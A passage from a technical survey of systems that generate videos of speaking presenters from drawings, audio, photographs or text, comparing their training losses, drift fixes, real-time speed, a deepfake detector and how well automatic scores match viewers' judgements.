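A + 0.05 ‖Φ(yₜ) − Φ(G(wₜ))‖ + 10 |yₜ − P(G(wₜ₋₂), G(wₜ₋₁))| + 10 |yₜ − P(yₜ₋₂, yₜ₋₁)|

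Like the loss that trained LumièreNet's autoencoder, the perceptual term (weight 0.05) compares features from an image-recognition network (Φ) instead of single pixels. Feature distances and pixel differences are on different scales, so the small weight doesn't mean that the term is unimportant.

The other two terms are temporal. In the first, the predictor receives two generated frames and must predict the real frame that follows. If a generated eye jumps sideways, the prediction gets worse and training corrects the generator. The second contains only real frames, so it trains the predictor and affects the generator only indirectly.

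Judging by these formulas, SeqPix2Pix uses neighbouring frames only during training. The other two systems feed the previous generated frame back in, whereas the finished SeqPix2Pix generator receives one drawing at a time. Its errors therefore cannot build up over a long lecture, but only the smoothness of the drawings helps keep a crease in the same place from frame to frame.

Kim and Ganapathi also replaced the patch-by-patch discriminator with one that scores the whole frame, reasoning that the drawing already determines the overall structure. That seems more like a reason to keep scoring patches and concentrate on texture.

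### Three loss settings compared

Kim and Ganapathi trained the network with the adversarial loss alone, then with the perceptual term, then with all the terms. They compared the output with real frames in two test sets of 4,641 and 3,368 images, using two measures. The first was squared error averaged over the pixels, for which lower is better. The second was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures.

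| Loss | Weights | Squared error, set 1 | Squared error, set 2 | SSIM, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 0, 0, 0 | 114.78 | 116.51 | 0.91 |
| With perceptual term | 0.05, 0, 0 | 80.68 | 77.06 | 0.93 |
| With all terms | 0.05, 10, 10 | 78.97 | 77.39 | 0.88 |

With the adversarial loss alone, the eyes were badly placed and stray pixels appeared around the mouth. Adding the perceptual term made some frames almost perfect, but others still had flaws around the eyes and mouth. Adding the temporal terms greatly improved the alignment of the eyes and helped the mouth, but neither was completely right, and the teeth became slightly blurred. Kim and Ganapathi thought the full model looked best, yet it had the lowest SSIM of the three.

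Part of the explanation is that the eyes are small. If together they cover 300 pixels of a 256 by 256 frame, they make up less than half a percent of it. The wall and the jacket dominate the average, so a crooked eye hardly changes it, even though any viewer would notice.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves more generally that, beyond a certain point, image restoration methods can bring a picture closer to the original only by making it look less natural. This holds for any measure of closeness, including SSIM, so a better score does not guarantee a more convincing picture.

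The low score may still reflect a real loss of quality. Both temporal terms compare pixels and so reward middling values, which could have softened the whole picture slightly, and SSIM is sensitive to lost contrast. Kim and Ganapathi also based their preference on their own inspection of the results, not on a test with viewers. All these measures score one frame at a time, so they miss flicker. In Everybody Dance Now, generating frames in pairs instead of one by one raised the score for the body only slightly, from 0.828 to 0.838, but those scores don't measure how the frames look in motion.

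### Extra discriminators for the face and hands

Speech2Video generates its frames with vid2vid, modified to give the hands and face more weight in the scoring. A hand covers a small part of the picture, so a discriminator that scores the whole frame gives little weight to a badly drawn one. Liao and colleagues marked each hand in the drawing with a coloured circle and painted the face white. The software finds these colours, cuts the matching three areas out of the generated frame, and passes them to the discriminator along with the full picture. They then tuned the weights to penalise faults in these areas more heavily. Unlike Everybody Dance Now, which adds a second generator for the face, Speech2Video changes only the scoring.

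When 248 people rated how clear the face was in each system's videos, Speech2Video averaged 4.01, Everybody Dance Now 3.66 and LumièreNet 3.52. The extra scoring probably helped, but the people and cameras also differed between the videos, and Liao and colleagues did not test their system without the extra scoring.

Liao and colleagues tested what happens when the skeleton drawing has no hands by training the network on a YouTube video in which motion blur had prevented them from fitting a hand skeleton. After 40 passes through the data, twice the usual number, the generated hands were still unclear. They concluded that the network needs detailed guidance about where each finger goes, and that sound cannot supply it. The blur in the training frames weakens this conclusion, because a network can hardly learn sharp fingers from blurred ones. Diffusion systems such as OmniHuman-1 have since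 generated whole presenters from audio without a drawn hand skeleton.

Hands remain difficult for the newer systems and still get separate treatment from researchers. *InfinityHuman* (2025) describes an audio-driven system whose developers collected 10,000 pairs of hand images and used a model that scores hand quality to guide further training. *Implicit Preference Alignment for Human Image Animation* (2026) describes extra training focused on the hand regions of pose-driven video, also to reduce blur and distortion.

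### Faults and their causes

Most of the visible faults begin before the image network starts work, in what the drawing leaves out or gets wrong.

| Fault | System | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven eyes, or eyes looking in different directions | LumièreNet | The pose image contains no gaze or blinks |
| Blurred fingers | LumièreNet | The lines between fingers are missing from the compressed pose image |
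| Smeared teeth | LumièreNet | The temporal terms, during fast movement |
| Stretched fingers | Early version of Speech2Video | Separately predicted 2D points with no fixed bone length |
| Missing arm | Everybody Dance Now | OpenPose did not detect the arm |
| False texture on loose clothes and hair | Everybody Dance Now | A stick figure shows neither |

The smeared teeth are the main exception, because they come from training the image network itself. Kim and Ganapathi report only that the blur appeared when they added the temporal terms, but the formula suggests a reason. The easiest way to predict the next frame is to copy the last one, so the first temporal term pulls each generated frame towards the real frame that follows, while the perceptual term pulls it towards the real frame for the same moment. These two real frames match on a still jacket but differ on a fast-moving mouth, where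 a compromise between them smears the teeth. Kim and Ganapathi thought the smearing was hard to notice while the video was playing.

Wrong pose estimates are more damaging because the network renders whatever the drawing contains. Zhou and colleagues found that drawings made of separate points led to missing or disconnected limbs. They replaced the points with solid shapes that show the position, direction and size of each body part. A second network filled in some of the remaining gaps while blending the person into the background.

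Diffusion models, like GANs, have this problem. *SDPose* (2025) shows a diffusion generator reproducing pose-estimation errors as visible failures, some of which disappear with a better estimator. Even a correct pose can cause problems. According to *StableAnimator++* (2025), diffusion models often lose the person's identity when the body in the photograph and the body supplying the movement differ greatly in size or position.

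The drawing doesn't show clothing or hair, so Chan and colleagues asked the people they filmed to avoid loose clothing and tie back long hair. They also filmed a wide range of movement, because the network sometimes failed on poses far from its training data, such as handstands. This problem matters less for a lecturer, who stays in roughly the same position.

### A detector for one system's videos

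Chan and colleagues thought their results were good enough to make a detector necessary, and they published one in the same paper. Its design is almost the same as the discriminator's. It receives two successive frames and estimates whether they are real or generated, so it can use both faults within a frame and changes between frames.

The software judges a whole video by multiplying the probabilities for all the pairs, so weak evidence adds up quickly. If the detector gives every pair a 60% chance of being synthetic, one second of video at 30 frames a second gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1. Those odds are too high, because multiplying treats the pairs as independent, but neighbouring pairs usually share the same faults.

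To train the detector, Chan and colleagues collected YouTube videos of 62 dancers, set 14 aside for testing and built a separate generator for each of the other 48. Using many people stopped the detector from learning only the looks of one or two. On the 14 new dancers, the detector's average accuracy was 95.7% when the movement came from the same person, 96.7% when it came from the singer Bruno Mars and 97.0% when it came from the ballerina Misty Copeland.

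The high scores apply only to videos from Everybody Dance Now. Every synthetic video in training and testing came from that system, so the detector may have learned faults specific to its generator. The detector was also trained only on dancers in front of a fixed camera, and it did not use speech or lip movement.

### A week of training for each person

Training vid2vid was the slowest part of Speech2Video. Liao and colleagues took about a week to make 20 passes through the data on eight Nvidia Tesla M40 processors. Wang and colleagues had earlier taken about ten days to train it for 2K video of streets, on eight newer V100s.

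After training, Speech2Video takes about half a second per frame on a single processor. At 30 frames a second, one minute of video takes 15 minutes to generate, and a ten-minute lecture takes two and a half hours. That is acceptable for a recorded course but far too slow for conversation. *Fast-Vid2Vid* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later cut the computation by a factor of eight to nine and reached 17 to 25 frames a second, and some current systems run in real time.

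Even with faster generation, the main limit is that each model can show only the person it was trained on. Each new presenter requires more training and new footage, about four hours of it for LumièreNet and three for Speech2Video. The image network may not need that much. Chan and colleagues filmed each person for 8 to 30 minutes, and Zhou and colleagues trained on YouTube videos of 4 to 12 minutes. But even a few minutes of footage with a steady camera, sharp frames and varied poses is much more than a photograph.

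A year later, the vid2vid team began to address this limit in *Few-shot Video-to-Video Synthesis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). They added a network that calculates some of the image generator's settings from one or more pictures of a new person. The parts that estimate movement and copy pixels stay the same because they work alike for everyone. After training on part of a collection of 1,500 dance videos, the system could animate a new person from a single picture. The poses in its videos were off by 6 pixels on average, compared with 13 to 17 for the alternatives. Results improved with more people in the training data and more pictures of the new person, but the system still tended to fail when the pose estimates failed.

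## Generating a presenter from one photograph, at length and live

The few-shot version of vid2vid could animate a new dancer from one picture, but it had learned about people only from dance videos. Newer systems start from general-purpose diffusion models, whose training sets Lin and colleagues put at around 100 million video clips. Such a model can generate plausible faces, sleeves and hands in motion before anyone adds speech, so the photograph only has to show which person and room to generate.

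A model no longer needs hours of footage to generate a convincing presenter, but it has to make up whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as her teeth if her mouth is closed. Corona and colleagues concede that VLOGGER's results can be plausible without being accurate in detail. They got closer to the real person by training the model further on a single video of that person.

### Diffusion in both stages

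Google's VLOGGER, published in 2024, still turns sound into movement and then movement into pictures, but it uses a diffusion model for each step. The movement model is a transformer, a network that relates parts of its input to one another through a mechanism called attention. From the sound, it generates facial expressions and joint angles for a three-dimensional body model. Because it starts from random noise, it can avoid LumièreNet's averaged gestures.

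The model generates each body pose as a change from the pose in the photograph:

pose in frame i = pose in the photograph + change in frame i

When Corona and colleagues had the model generate complete poses instead, the jitter in the finished video nearly doubled, from 3.58 to 6.56, and the FID rose from 15.4 to 52.3. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. Training also penalises differences between successive frames, more heavily for the head and hands than for facial expressions. This makes the hands steadier but perhaps the video less lively.

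The picture model extends Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. Corona and colleagues froze the original network, trained a copy of part of it to accept drawings of the body, and added layers that link successive frames. One kind of drawing marks where each part of the body is. To make another kind, the software paints colours from the photograph onto the visible surface of the body model, moves the model into the new pose and renders it. The resulting image has holes where the photograph didn't show the body, and the network fills them in.

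Corona and colleagues compared the drawings by animating the first frame of each test video with the real movement from the rest. The hands' closeness to the real frames was 17.8 decibels with 2D points, 18.2 with a dense drawing of the body and 19.1 when the drawing also included colours from the photograph. Training on single images before video raised it to 20.0. The total gain of 2.2 decibels means about 40% less squared error.

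VLOGGER's training set, MENTOR, contains about 2,200 hours of ten-second clips, mostly of one person facing the camera and speaking English. The team removed clips with changing backgrounds, poor sound or unsteady pose estimates. They also removed clips in which the software could not find the hands at all, as happens when people hold things, so few of the remaining clips show people handling objects. The variety of people in MENTOR helped VLOGGER work about equally well across skin tones and ages, while the older systems in the comparison did clearly worse for some groups.

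VLOGGER generates a fixed number of frames at a time. To make a longer video, it continues from the end of the previous clip, with half of each new clip overlapping the old one. Corona and colleagues report that this works for thousands of frames. They measured the face carefully but judged the gestures only by looking at them, because there was no earlier system to compare with.

Some of the face measures are also doubtful for videos that score about as well as real footage. On one test set, real footage scored 7.79 on a measure of lip-sync error, while the best of eight VLOGGER videos for each person averaged 7.04, which would mean the generated videos were better synchronised than the real ones.

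### How sound, pose and a photograph enter OmniHuman-1

ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 (2025) needs no intermediate body model. A single diffusion transformer goes from sound and a photograph to video. Lin and colleagues started with Seaweed, a text-to-video model, and added the other inputs to it. The network works on latent codes, cut into small pieces called tokens. Each input enters in its own way:

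- **Text** uses the branch that Seaweed already had.
- **Sound** first passes through wav2vec, an existing speech network. For each frame, the software joins the sound features for that moment with those just before and after. Every block of the transformer can then draw on them through cross-attention.
- **Pose** arrives as heatmaps, pictures in which bright spots mark the joints. A small encoder compresses them, and the software stacks the result on the noisy video codes, so that each joint lines up with its place in the frame.
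- **The reference image** goes through the same encoder as the video. The software puts its tokens into one sequence with the video tokens, and the transformer processes them together.

Many earlier systems used a second trainable copy of the whole network to process the reference photograph. OmniHuman-1 processes the photograph and the video with the same network, so it adds no parameters for this step. Each token's position code normally records its place in the frame and its time in the video. For the photograph, Lin and colleagues set the time to zero, which lets the network distinguish it from the video frames.

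Cross-attention ruined the lip sync in Yang and colleagues' gesture system but not in OmniHuman-1, probably because OmniHuman-1 first prepares separate audio tokens for each frame.

Like Yang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues use guidance to make the video follow the sound more closely. Strong guidance gave the characters pronounced wrinkles, and weak guidance spoiled the lip sync and made the movement duller. They therefore start with strong guidance and reduce it as the noise disappears.

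### Training on the footage that filters reject

Audio-driven systems usually train on heavily filtered video. If a clip has music over it, or the speaker's lips are out of sight, the sound doesn't correspond to the visible movement, and the network learns a false connection or none at all. Lin and colleagues collected 18,700 hours of video of people, but only 13% passed their filters for lip sync and visible pose, leaving about 2,400 hours, hardly more than VLOGGER had. The roughly 16,000 rejected hours still show people walking, turning, playing instruments and picking things up.

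Lin and colleagues used the rejected footage by following two principles. They call an input strong if it closely determines movement, so pose is stronger than sound, and sound is stronger than text. The first principle is that training for a task with a strong input can also use data from a task with a weaker one. A clip with useless sound can still train the network with a written description and a reference image, and the network can use what it learns about movement when it works from sound.

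The other principle is that stronger inputs should appear less often in training. If a clip comes with both sound and pose, the network can get the movement from the pose and learn almost nothing from the sound. Training therefore begins with text and the reference image, adds sound in a middle stage and adds pose only at the end. The share of training that includes each input halves at each step from text to reference image to sound to pose.

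To test the mixture, Lin and colleagues trained versions with different shares of audio-driven data. In the 100% version, all the footage had passed the filters. Twenty people compared the results for 50 samples without knowing which version was which, and chose the best on each of five criteria. They could abstain, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Share of audio-driven training | Identity | Lip sync | Visual quality | Variety of action | Overall |
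|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.84 | 11.59 | 21.59 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| 50% | 50.87 | 53.62 | 44.93 | 40.58 | 69.57 |
| 100% | 11.59 | 30.43 | 13.04 | 36.23 | 17.93 |

With too little audio-driven training, the lips follow the sound badly. If all the training is audio-driven, the network loses the person's identity and fails on complicated pictures. The even mixture also gave the best lip sync, although half of its training had no sound. The test shows clearly that rejected footage is worth using, but with only three settings it doesn't show that 50% is the best share of audio-driven training.

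Lin and colleagues compared the finished model with CyberHost, an earlier one-stage system by much of the same team, on 269 videos of 119 people. The lip-sync score rose from 6.63 to 7.44. FID improved only slightly, from 33.0 to 31.6, and so did software's confidence in recognising the hands, from 0.884 to 0.898. The variance of hand positions nearly doubled, from 24.7 to 47.6, so the hands move about 40% further from their average position. This is a large change from the still hands of the early systems, but the variance doesn't show whether the gestures are fitting.

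### What is left for pose to do

OmniHuman-1's pose input is switched off when it generates video from audio, but the share of training that included pose still affects the result. When Lin and colleagues included pose in 20% of the training, the audio-driven presenter gestured intensely and constantly, with blurred hands and wrong fingers. At 80%, the presenter hardly changed position, because the network had come to rely on the missing pose input. They settled on 50%, which fits their halving rule only if it is a share of the audio-driven training. They give sample frames but no scores, so the evidence shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

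In *AudioAvatar*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a system that drives a whole-body avatar, built from one image, directly from audio. They argue against using pose as a step between sound and picture, calling it a lossy bottleneck in which errors from tracking the body and from fitting its movement to another person add up. The lost details include lips closing on a "b" or "p", puffed cheeks, blinks and small finger movements. LumièreNet had the same trouble with lips and eyes, which its pose images did not show.

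Some systems now use text as well as audio to direct the avatar's movement. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an avatar for the time. The audio of the reply doesn't indicate that the avatar should look at a watch. In the paper's system, a language model writes the reply, an instruction for the action and a description of how the avatar should look afterwards. The video generator follows the instruction while the avatar speaks, then holds the avatar in that final state until the user speaks again.

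Written instructions are much less exact than poses. "Raises her left hand" leaves the height, the speed and the position of the fingers up to the generator. Developers who need a particular movement still use poses, which OmniHuman-1 accepts alone or together with sound. Some recent conversational systems, including the one in *Seamless Interaction*, still draw a skeleton before they generate the picture. Pose estimation also remains common for choosing training clips and for measuring hands in the finished video.

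### Why long videos drift

Most video generators make a few seconds at a time, so they build a longer video in pieces, often called chunks or blocks, each starting from what the model has already generated. Models are ordinarily trained to continue real footage, but in use they continue their own output, which has errors such as a slightly wrong skin tone or a blurred ear. Each new piece builds on those errors. This causes drift, as with the cars that slowly changed colour in vid2vid's street scenes.

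A simple model shows why the length of the video matters so much. Suppose that each chunk adds a small error b and passes on a fraction a of the error it received:

error after chunk k = a × (error after chunk k − 1) + b

If b is 1 and a video has 120 chunks, or two minutes at one chunk a second, the errors add up to 120 when a is exactly 1. If a is 1.02, so that each chunk makes old errors slightly worse, they reach about 490. If a is 0.9, they level off near 10 however long the video runs. Reducing b improves each chunk, but the errors stop building up over a long video only if a is below 1.

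In *Vorch-Streamer*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the face in the first frame with the face in every later second, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After two minutes, the score for LTX 2.3, an open model that generates video with sound, had fallen to about 0.42. The score for their version, retrained for long videos, stayed between 0.73 and 0.77.

Han and colleagues' model generates video in blocks of about one second. They varied which earlier blocks it could use and measured the face match in the last ten seconds of each video. With only the three latest blocks, the score was 0.28. Adding the first three blocks of the video raised it to 0.64, because those blocks give the model a fixed reference for how the person looked at the start. Cutting the recent blocks from three to one raised it again, to 0.75, because recent blocks contain most of the accumulated error.

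These scores can be misleadingly high when a presenter hardly moves, because its appearance then hardly changes. When Han and colleagues skipped one stage of training, the model got a perfect score for identity, but a measure of movement fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

Other systems also refer back to the start. For each new segment, OmniHuman-1 uses the reference image and the last five frames of the previous segment. In 30-second tests, a version trained with the reference image only 30% of the time accumulated more noise and colour shifts than one trained with it 70% of the time. InteractiveAvatar keeps one memory of the last few seconds and another of a small set of older frames that differ from each other. The older frames help prevent distortion in objects such as a watch face. This memory is small, though, and Song and colleagues report that objects can gradually disappear in long videos.

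### Training a model to recover

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar-Forever*, train directly for recovery. Their system takes a photograph, a recording and a text prompt, and it uses LTX 2.3, with 22 billion parameters, as its base. Each training example is a video cut into six chunks, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Half of the time, the software damages the opening chunk, for instance with noise, blur, false colours or missing areas.
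2. The model generates the next chunk from the damaged one and the matching sound. It then generates three more, each from its own previous output. It learns nothing yet.
3. The software takes the sixth chunk, which is real footage, and adds noise to it.
4. The model has to remove that noise while its context is the last chunk it generated. Training uses only the error in this step.

If c is the real sixth chunk, ε is random noise and σ is the amount of noise, the model receives (1 − σ)c + σε, and the loss is

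L = E‖v − (ε − c)‖²

Here v is the model's output, and ε − c is the direction from the clean chunk to the noise, so going the opposite way leads back to the clean chunk. This is the ordinary loss for flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion training described earlier, except that the context contains the errors the model makes in real use. The clean target trains the model to return to a sharp, correctly coloured face even when its own last chunk was blurred and miscoloured. In the simple model above, this training pushes the value of a below 1.

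When Li and colleagues trained the model to produce the real footage immediately after the damage, with no generated chunks in between, it learned to repair that kind of damage, but its long videos still developed spots and a colour cast. One generated chunk in between helped somewhat, and four gave the most stable result. This is probably because blur added by software doesn't look like the model's own errors. This comparison is also based on sample frames.

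Vorch-Streamer trains on longer runs, in which the model generates 12 to 21 seconds from its own output and a slower teacher model corrects the entire run. When Han and colleagues corrected only the last five blocks, drift was nearly five times as high, and the identity score fell from almost 1.00 to 0.70. This seems to contradict *Avatar-Forever*, where correcting only the final chunk works well, but the methods differ in other ways. Avatar-Forever generates only about five seconds in each training example, corrects towards real target chunks and always has the first frame as a reference.

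The "real" videos that both teams trained on were generated by LTX 2.3, because long clips with steady identity, good sound and enough movement are hard to find online. Li and colleagues filtered theirs for quality and rejected clips in which little moved except the camera. Generated videos are cheap to make and give precise control, but a model trained on them is unlikely to learn gestures that LTX 2.3 never makes.

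Li and colleagues tested Avatar-Forever on 30-second videos and also show one that runs for more than 11 minutes without visible drift. The longer video is impressive, but it is only one example, so "forever" in the title describes the design more than a measured result.

### Four steps instead of thirty

A stable model can still be slow. LTX 2.3 normally removes noise in 30 steps, each of which runs the whole network. Distillation trains a student model to reach a similar result in far fewer steps.

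Avatar-Forever, Vorch-Streamer and InteractiveAvatar all use distribution matching distillation. The student makes a video in a few steps, and the software adds noise to it. Two other networks then estimate in which direction the noisy video would become more likely. One of them, s_real, represents the teacher's videos. The other, s_fake, trains continually on the student's latest videos and represents those. The student changes according to

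∇L = −E[(s_real − s_fake) × ∂G/∂θ]

where G is the student's video and θ are its parameters. If the two estimates agree, the student's videos already resemble the teacher's and nothing changes. If the student makes too many videos with stiff necks, s_fake points towards stiff necks and s_real points elsewhere, and the difference moves the student away from them. The student doesn't have to copy any particular video, which would be hard in four steps. It only has to produce the same kinds of video about as often.

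In practice the student tends to lose some variety, because the formula penalizes it more for making videos the teacher would never make than for leaving out kinds that the teacher does make. When Han and colleagues distilled their model from 20 steps to four, the movement measure fell from 0.31 to 0.27 and FVD, the video counterpart of FID, worsened from 443 to 550. Lip sync and the accuracy of the spoken words improved, probably because the same stage of training also dealt with drift.

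Most developers train for speed and stability in one long sequence of stages. Li and colleagues train for them separately from the same starting point, θ₀, and add the changes together at the end:

final model = θ₀ + change from distillation + change from recovery training

Recovery training changes only a small set of added weights, and those changes may not work well in combination with distillation. On 30-second videos, Google's Gemini model rated the distilled model 3.96 out of 5 without recovery training and 4.11 with it. FID (lower is better) fell from 39.5 to 35.0. Recovery training alone scored 2.31 and produced blurred faces, so most of the quality at four steps comes from distillation.

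The last gain in speed comes from feature caching. Avatar-Forever generates each chunk with the first chunk and the latest one as context. These two don't change while the new chunk is generated, so the model processes them only at the first step and reuses the stored results in later steps. If all chunks are the same size, four steps with three chunks each would take 12 chunk computations, and caching reduces that to six.

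With the cache, Avatar-Forever generates 27.2 frames a second at 768 by 512 pixels on one Nvidia H100, including decoding into frames. Thirty seconds of video take 26.7 seconds to make, against 38.9 without the cache, so on this hardware only the cached version is fast enough for a live conversation. The cache reduces quality slightly. Gemini's score on one set of 30-second videos fell from 4.32 to 4.23, and viewers also rated the two versions almost the same.

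### Generating the voice as well

Vorch-Streamer and Omni-LiveAvatar generate the face, voice and room together from a user's description of a person and the words to be spoken, without a recording or photograph. They use nearly the same models and methods as audio-driven video.

Text doesn't fix the timing of speech as a recording does, so a model that generates its output in one-second blocks needs a way to match words to each block. When Han and colleagues supplied the complete text for every block, the model rushed through it and got the words wrong, with a word error rate of 184%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Cutting the text into short segments reduced the rate to 63%, but the model still repeated words where segments met.

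They use a speech-planning model to turn the text into 25 units a second, which provide the timing for the mouth that would otherwise come from a recording. Each block receives only the units for its own second, and the error rate falls to 7.9%. The planner also lets a user interrupt the avatar and change what it is about to say.

*Omni-LiveAvatar* describes another way to deliver the text, in which the description of the person and scene stays fixed while the words arrive one second at a time with the video. Giving the model all the words at once reduced its lip-sync score from 6.76 to 4.47 and made the voice much less natural. The model also works on four one-second blocks together, with more noise in the later ones. Earlier blocks can still change in response to later ones, which limits drift, and the sound already planned for the next few seconds helps the model generate the picture.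 Without this overlap, the score for natural speech fell from 3.19 to 1.93.

Vorch-Streamer makes 27.1 frames a second on one H200. Omni-LiveAvatar makes 19.6 in five-second clips and 22.0 in one-minute videos on the same processor. Its developers call that real time, though it falls slightly short of the 24 frames a second that Han and colleagues use as the playback rate. Both models give up some quality to get there:

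| Measure | Vorch-Streamer | Its slow teacher | Omni-LiveAvatar | Its slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames a second | 27.12 | 1.83 | 19.57 | 0.60 |
| Lip sync (higher is better) | 6.62 | 6.80 | 6.16 | 6.89 |
| Word errors | 7.92% | 7.59% | – | – |
| Natural speech (higher is better) | – | – | 3.19 | 3.54 |
| Correct anatomy (higher is better) | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

The two halves of the table shouldn't be compared, because Han and colleagues tested videos of about two minutes, while these figures for Omni-LiveAvatar come from five-second clips.

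Han and colleagues also tested SoulX-FlashTalk, which works from a picture and a recording. With a synthetic voice and a generated first frame, it scored 8.69 for lip sync and kept the face closer to the original than Vorch-Streamer did, but it ran at only 5 frames a second on one processor. A company that already has a photograph and a script may still get better-looking video by generating the voice and video separately.

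A model can generate the voice and still work from a photograph. *OmniMate* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a first frame and can also use up to four pictures of the person and a sample of their voice. The system generates speech, movement and sounds such as applause at 27.6 frames a second, and its quality held up in four-minute tests. It receives a progress number that rises from 1 to 1,000 as it delivers a reply and is zero when it should listen. The number depends on a language model's estimate of how long the reply will take, and when the estimate is wrong, words can be skipped or repeated.

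### What real-time speed costs

Undistilled general-purpose video models are still slow. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting generated videos of people speaking in public, Wan 2.2 took about 33 minutes to make each five-second clip on one H200. The clips are not audio-driven, but they show the same kind of scene.

| System | Frame size | Processor | Speed |
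|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 1280 × 720 | H200 | 33 minutes for 5 seconds |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1280 × 720 | H200 | 12 minutes for 5 seconds |
| LTX 2.3, distilled | 1280 × 720 | H200 | 3 minutes for 5 seconds |
| Omni-LiveAvatar | 512 × 768 | H200 | 22.0 frames a second |
| InteractiveAvatar | 1024 × 576 | H100 | 26.7 frames a second |
| Vorch-Streamer | 768 × 512 | H200 | 27.1 frames a second |
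| Avatar-Forever | 768 × 512 | H100 | 27.2 frames a second |
| OmniMate | 480p | H100 | 27.6 frames a second |

Avatar-Forever makes a five-second clip in 4.2 seconds, more than 450 times faster than Wan 2.2 did. This overstates its advantage, because the DF26 clips have 2.3 times as many pixels and computation grows faster than the pixel count. Even the distilled LTX 2.3, which has the same base model as Avatar-Forever, took three minutes. Some of that gap is probably overhead, such as loading the model for each clip.

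Most of InteractiveAvatar's speed comes from distillation, without which it generates 1.27 frames a second instead of 26.7. Song and colleagues also measured six undistilled audio-driven systems, and none reached one frame a second. Baidu's Speech2Video generated about two frames a second in 2020 on much weaker hardware, but it needed a week of training for each person.

The main tradeoff for live speed is a smaller frame, well below the 2K that HeyGen offers for finished videos. Picture quality suffers less. InteractiveAvatar's FVD, where lower is better, was 701, while the best slow system scored 633 and several others scored worse than InteractiveAvatar. Part of InteractiveAvatar's speed comes from using a smaller base model, with 5 billion parameters, so distillation isn't responsible for all of the lost quality.

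Control suffers more, because a live system can't prepare a gesture for a word that nobody has planned yet, and nobody can choose the best of eight attempts. None of the five live systems in the table takes a skeleton as input, so text is the main way to direct the hands. Song and colleagues found that an object the photograph doesn't show, such as a book the avatar is told to open, may suddenly appear.

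Frame rate also doesn't measure how long a user waits for an answer. InteractiveAvatar takes about 2.6 seconds to show the first frame of a reply, and OmniMate takes 3.5 seconds. In InteractiveAvatar, the language model and its voice take 1.6 seconds of that time, and the video generator takes about half a second. People notice much shorter pauses in conversation, and faster video generation alone would remove only a small part of the delay.

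The hardware is still expensive. The H100 and H200 are data-centre processors, and Li and colleagues note that Avatar-Forever isn't yet optimised for consumer machines. Song and colleagues reach InteractiveAvatar's speed by running its generator and decoder on separate processors. Training takes far more processors, with 64 H100s for InteractiveAvatar and up to 64 H200s for Vorch-Streamer, though Omni-LiveAvatar needed only eight. But each model is trained once, and a new presenter then needs only a photograph or a written description.

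## How real the results look to viewers

Developers mostly compare presenter systems by automatic scores, because scoring thousands of clips with software is cheaper than paying a panel to watch them. The scores help in tuning a model, but they don't show whether viewers would mistake the video for a real recording. Tests with viewers do measure this, and the results depend heavily on the setting. A silent clip of a few seconds deceives far more people than a live conversation.

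### What the automatic scores measure

The usual lip-sync scores come from SyncNet, a network that turns a short piece of sound and the matching pictures of the mouth into two lists of numbers. The lists are close together when the mouth fits the sound. The software shifts the sound against the picture one frame at a time and measures the distance at each position. The smallest distance is a score in its own right, called LSE-D. Lip-sync confidence, or LSE-C, is

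confidence = median distance − smallest distance

If the lists are 7 apart at the best position and 12 apart at a typical one, the confidence is 5. A high value means one alignment fits much better than the others. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, consider SyncNet good at measuring a delay between sound and picture, but unstable as a measure of quality because the result also changes with the brightness of the picture and the crop around the mouth.

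As VLOGGER's results showed, generated video can score higher than real video on lip-sync. *Beyond Lip Sync* (Tang, 2026) tested several systems on recordings of 50 people. The real recordings had an average confidence of 4.02, while the output of HeyGen's lip-sync service reached 5.37. One likely reason is that some developers train their generators against SyncNet, so the generators learn to do whatever raises the score. Once a generator scores higher than real footage, a further increase can hardly mean that its videos look more real.

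Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *PVSync*, asked 180 raters how well the mouth matched the speech in 324 clips from 13 generators. The raters' ranking of the generators had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking by lip-sync confidence, where 1 would mean the same order. Stephen and colleagues also propose a new measure that checks each speech sound separately, which reached a correlation of 0.83. This measure can detect lips that never close for the "p" in "play", an error too brief to change a whole clip's average much. However, the team had corrected the timing of every clip beforehand, which removed the kind of error that SyncNet measures best.

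Other scores measure how far generated video is from real video. To calculate FVD, as *FacEDiT* (2025) describes it, an existing video network converts each clip into a list of features. Software then compares the features of the generated clips with those of the real ones. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distance is

(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

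The score describes a whole set of clips, so it can't show whether any particular clip is convincing. A set where every presenter looks slightly blurry could score the same as a set with mostly perfect presenters and a few grotesque ones, though the second set would deceive more viewers. FVD and FID can also be biased when the set is small, and Quignon and colleagues note that tests of talking heads usually use small sets.

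Hand confidence is pose estimation software's estimate of how likely it is to have found the points of the hand. It tends to fall when fingers blur or merge. It can be high for a sharp hand that lies motionless on a desk, even if the presenter looks stiff, and low for a real hand that is moving fast.

Some measures do agree with viewers' preferences. In Tang's study, 19 raters chose the best of eight systems on several criteria. Their choices correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.91) with how closely the amount of fine detail in the mouth matched the real recording, but almost not at all with pixel error inside the mouth region. Quignon and colleagues combined eight measures of the face and its movement into one score, which correlated at 0.87 with viewers' preferences among 17 generators. But preferences only rank the generators. They don't show whether the best of the 17 still looks obviously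 fake, or whether even the worst could deceive someone glancing at a phone.

### Speech2Video in 2020

Liao and colleagues asked 112 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate five videos without telling them that one was real. The other four were generated, two with a real voice and two with a synthetic voice. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Generated, real voice | Generated, synthetic voice | Real clip |
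|---|---|---|---|
| The body is complete | 4.12 | 4.07 | 4.28 |
| The face is clear | 4.21 | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| The motion looks natural | 2.86 | 2.67 | 4.45 |
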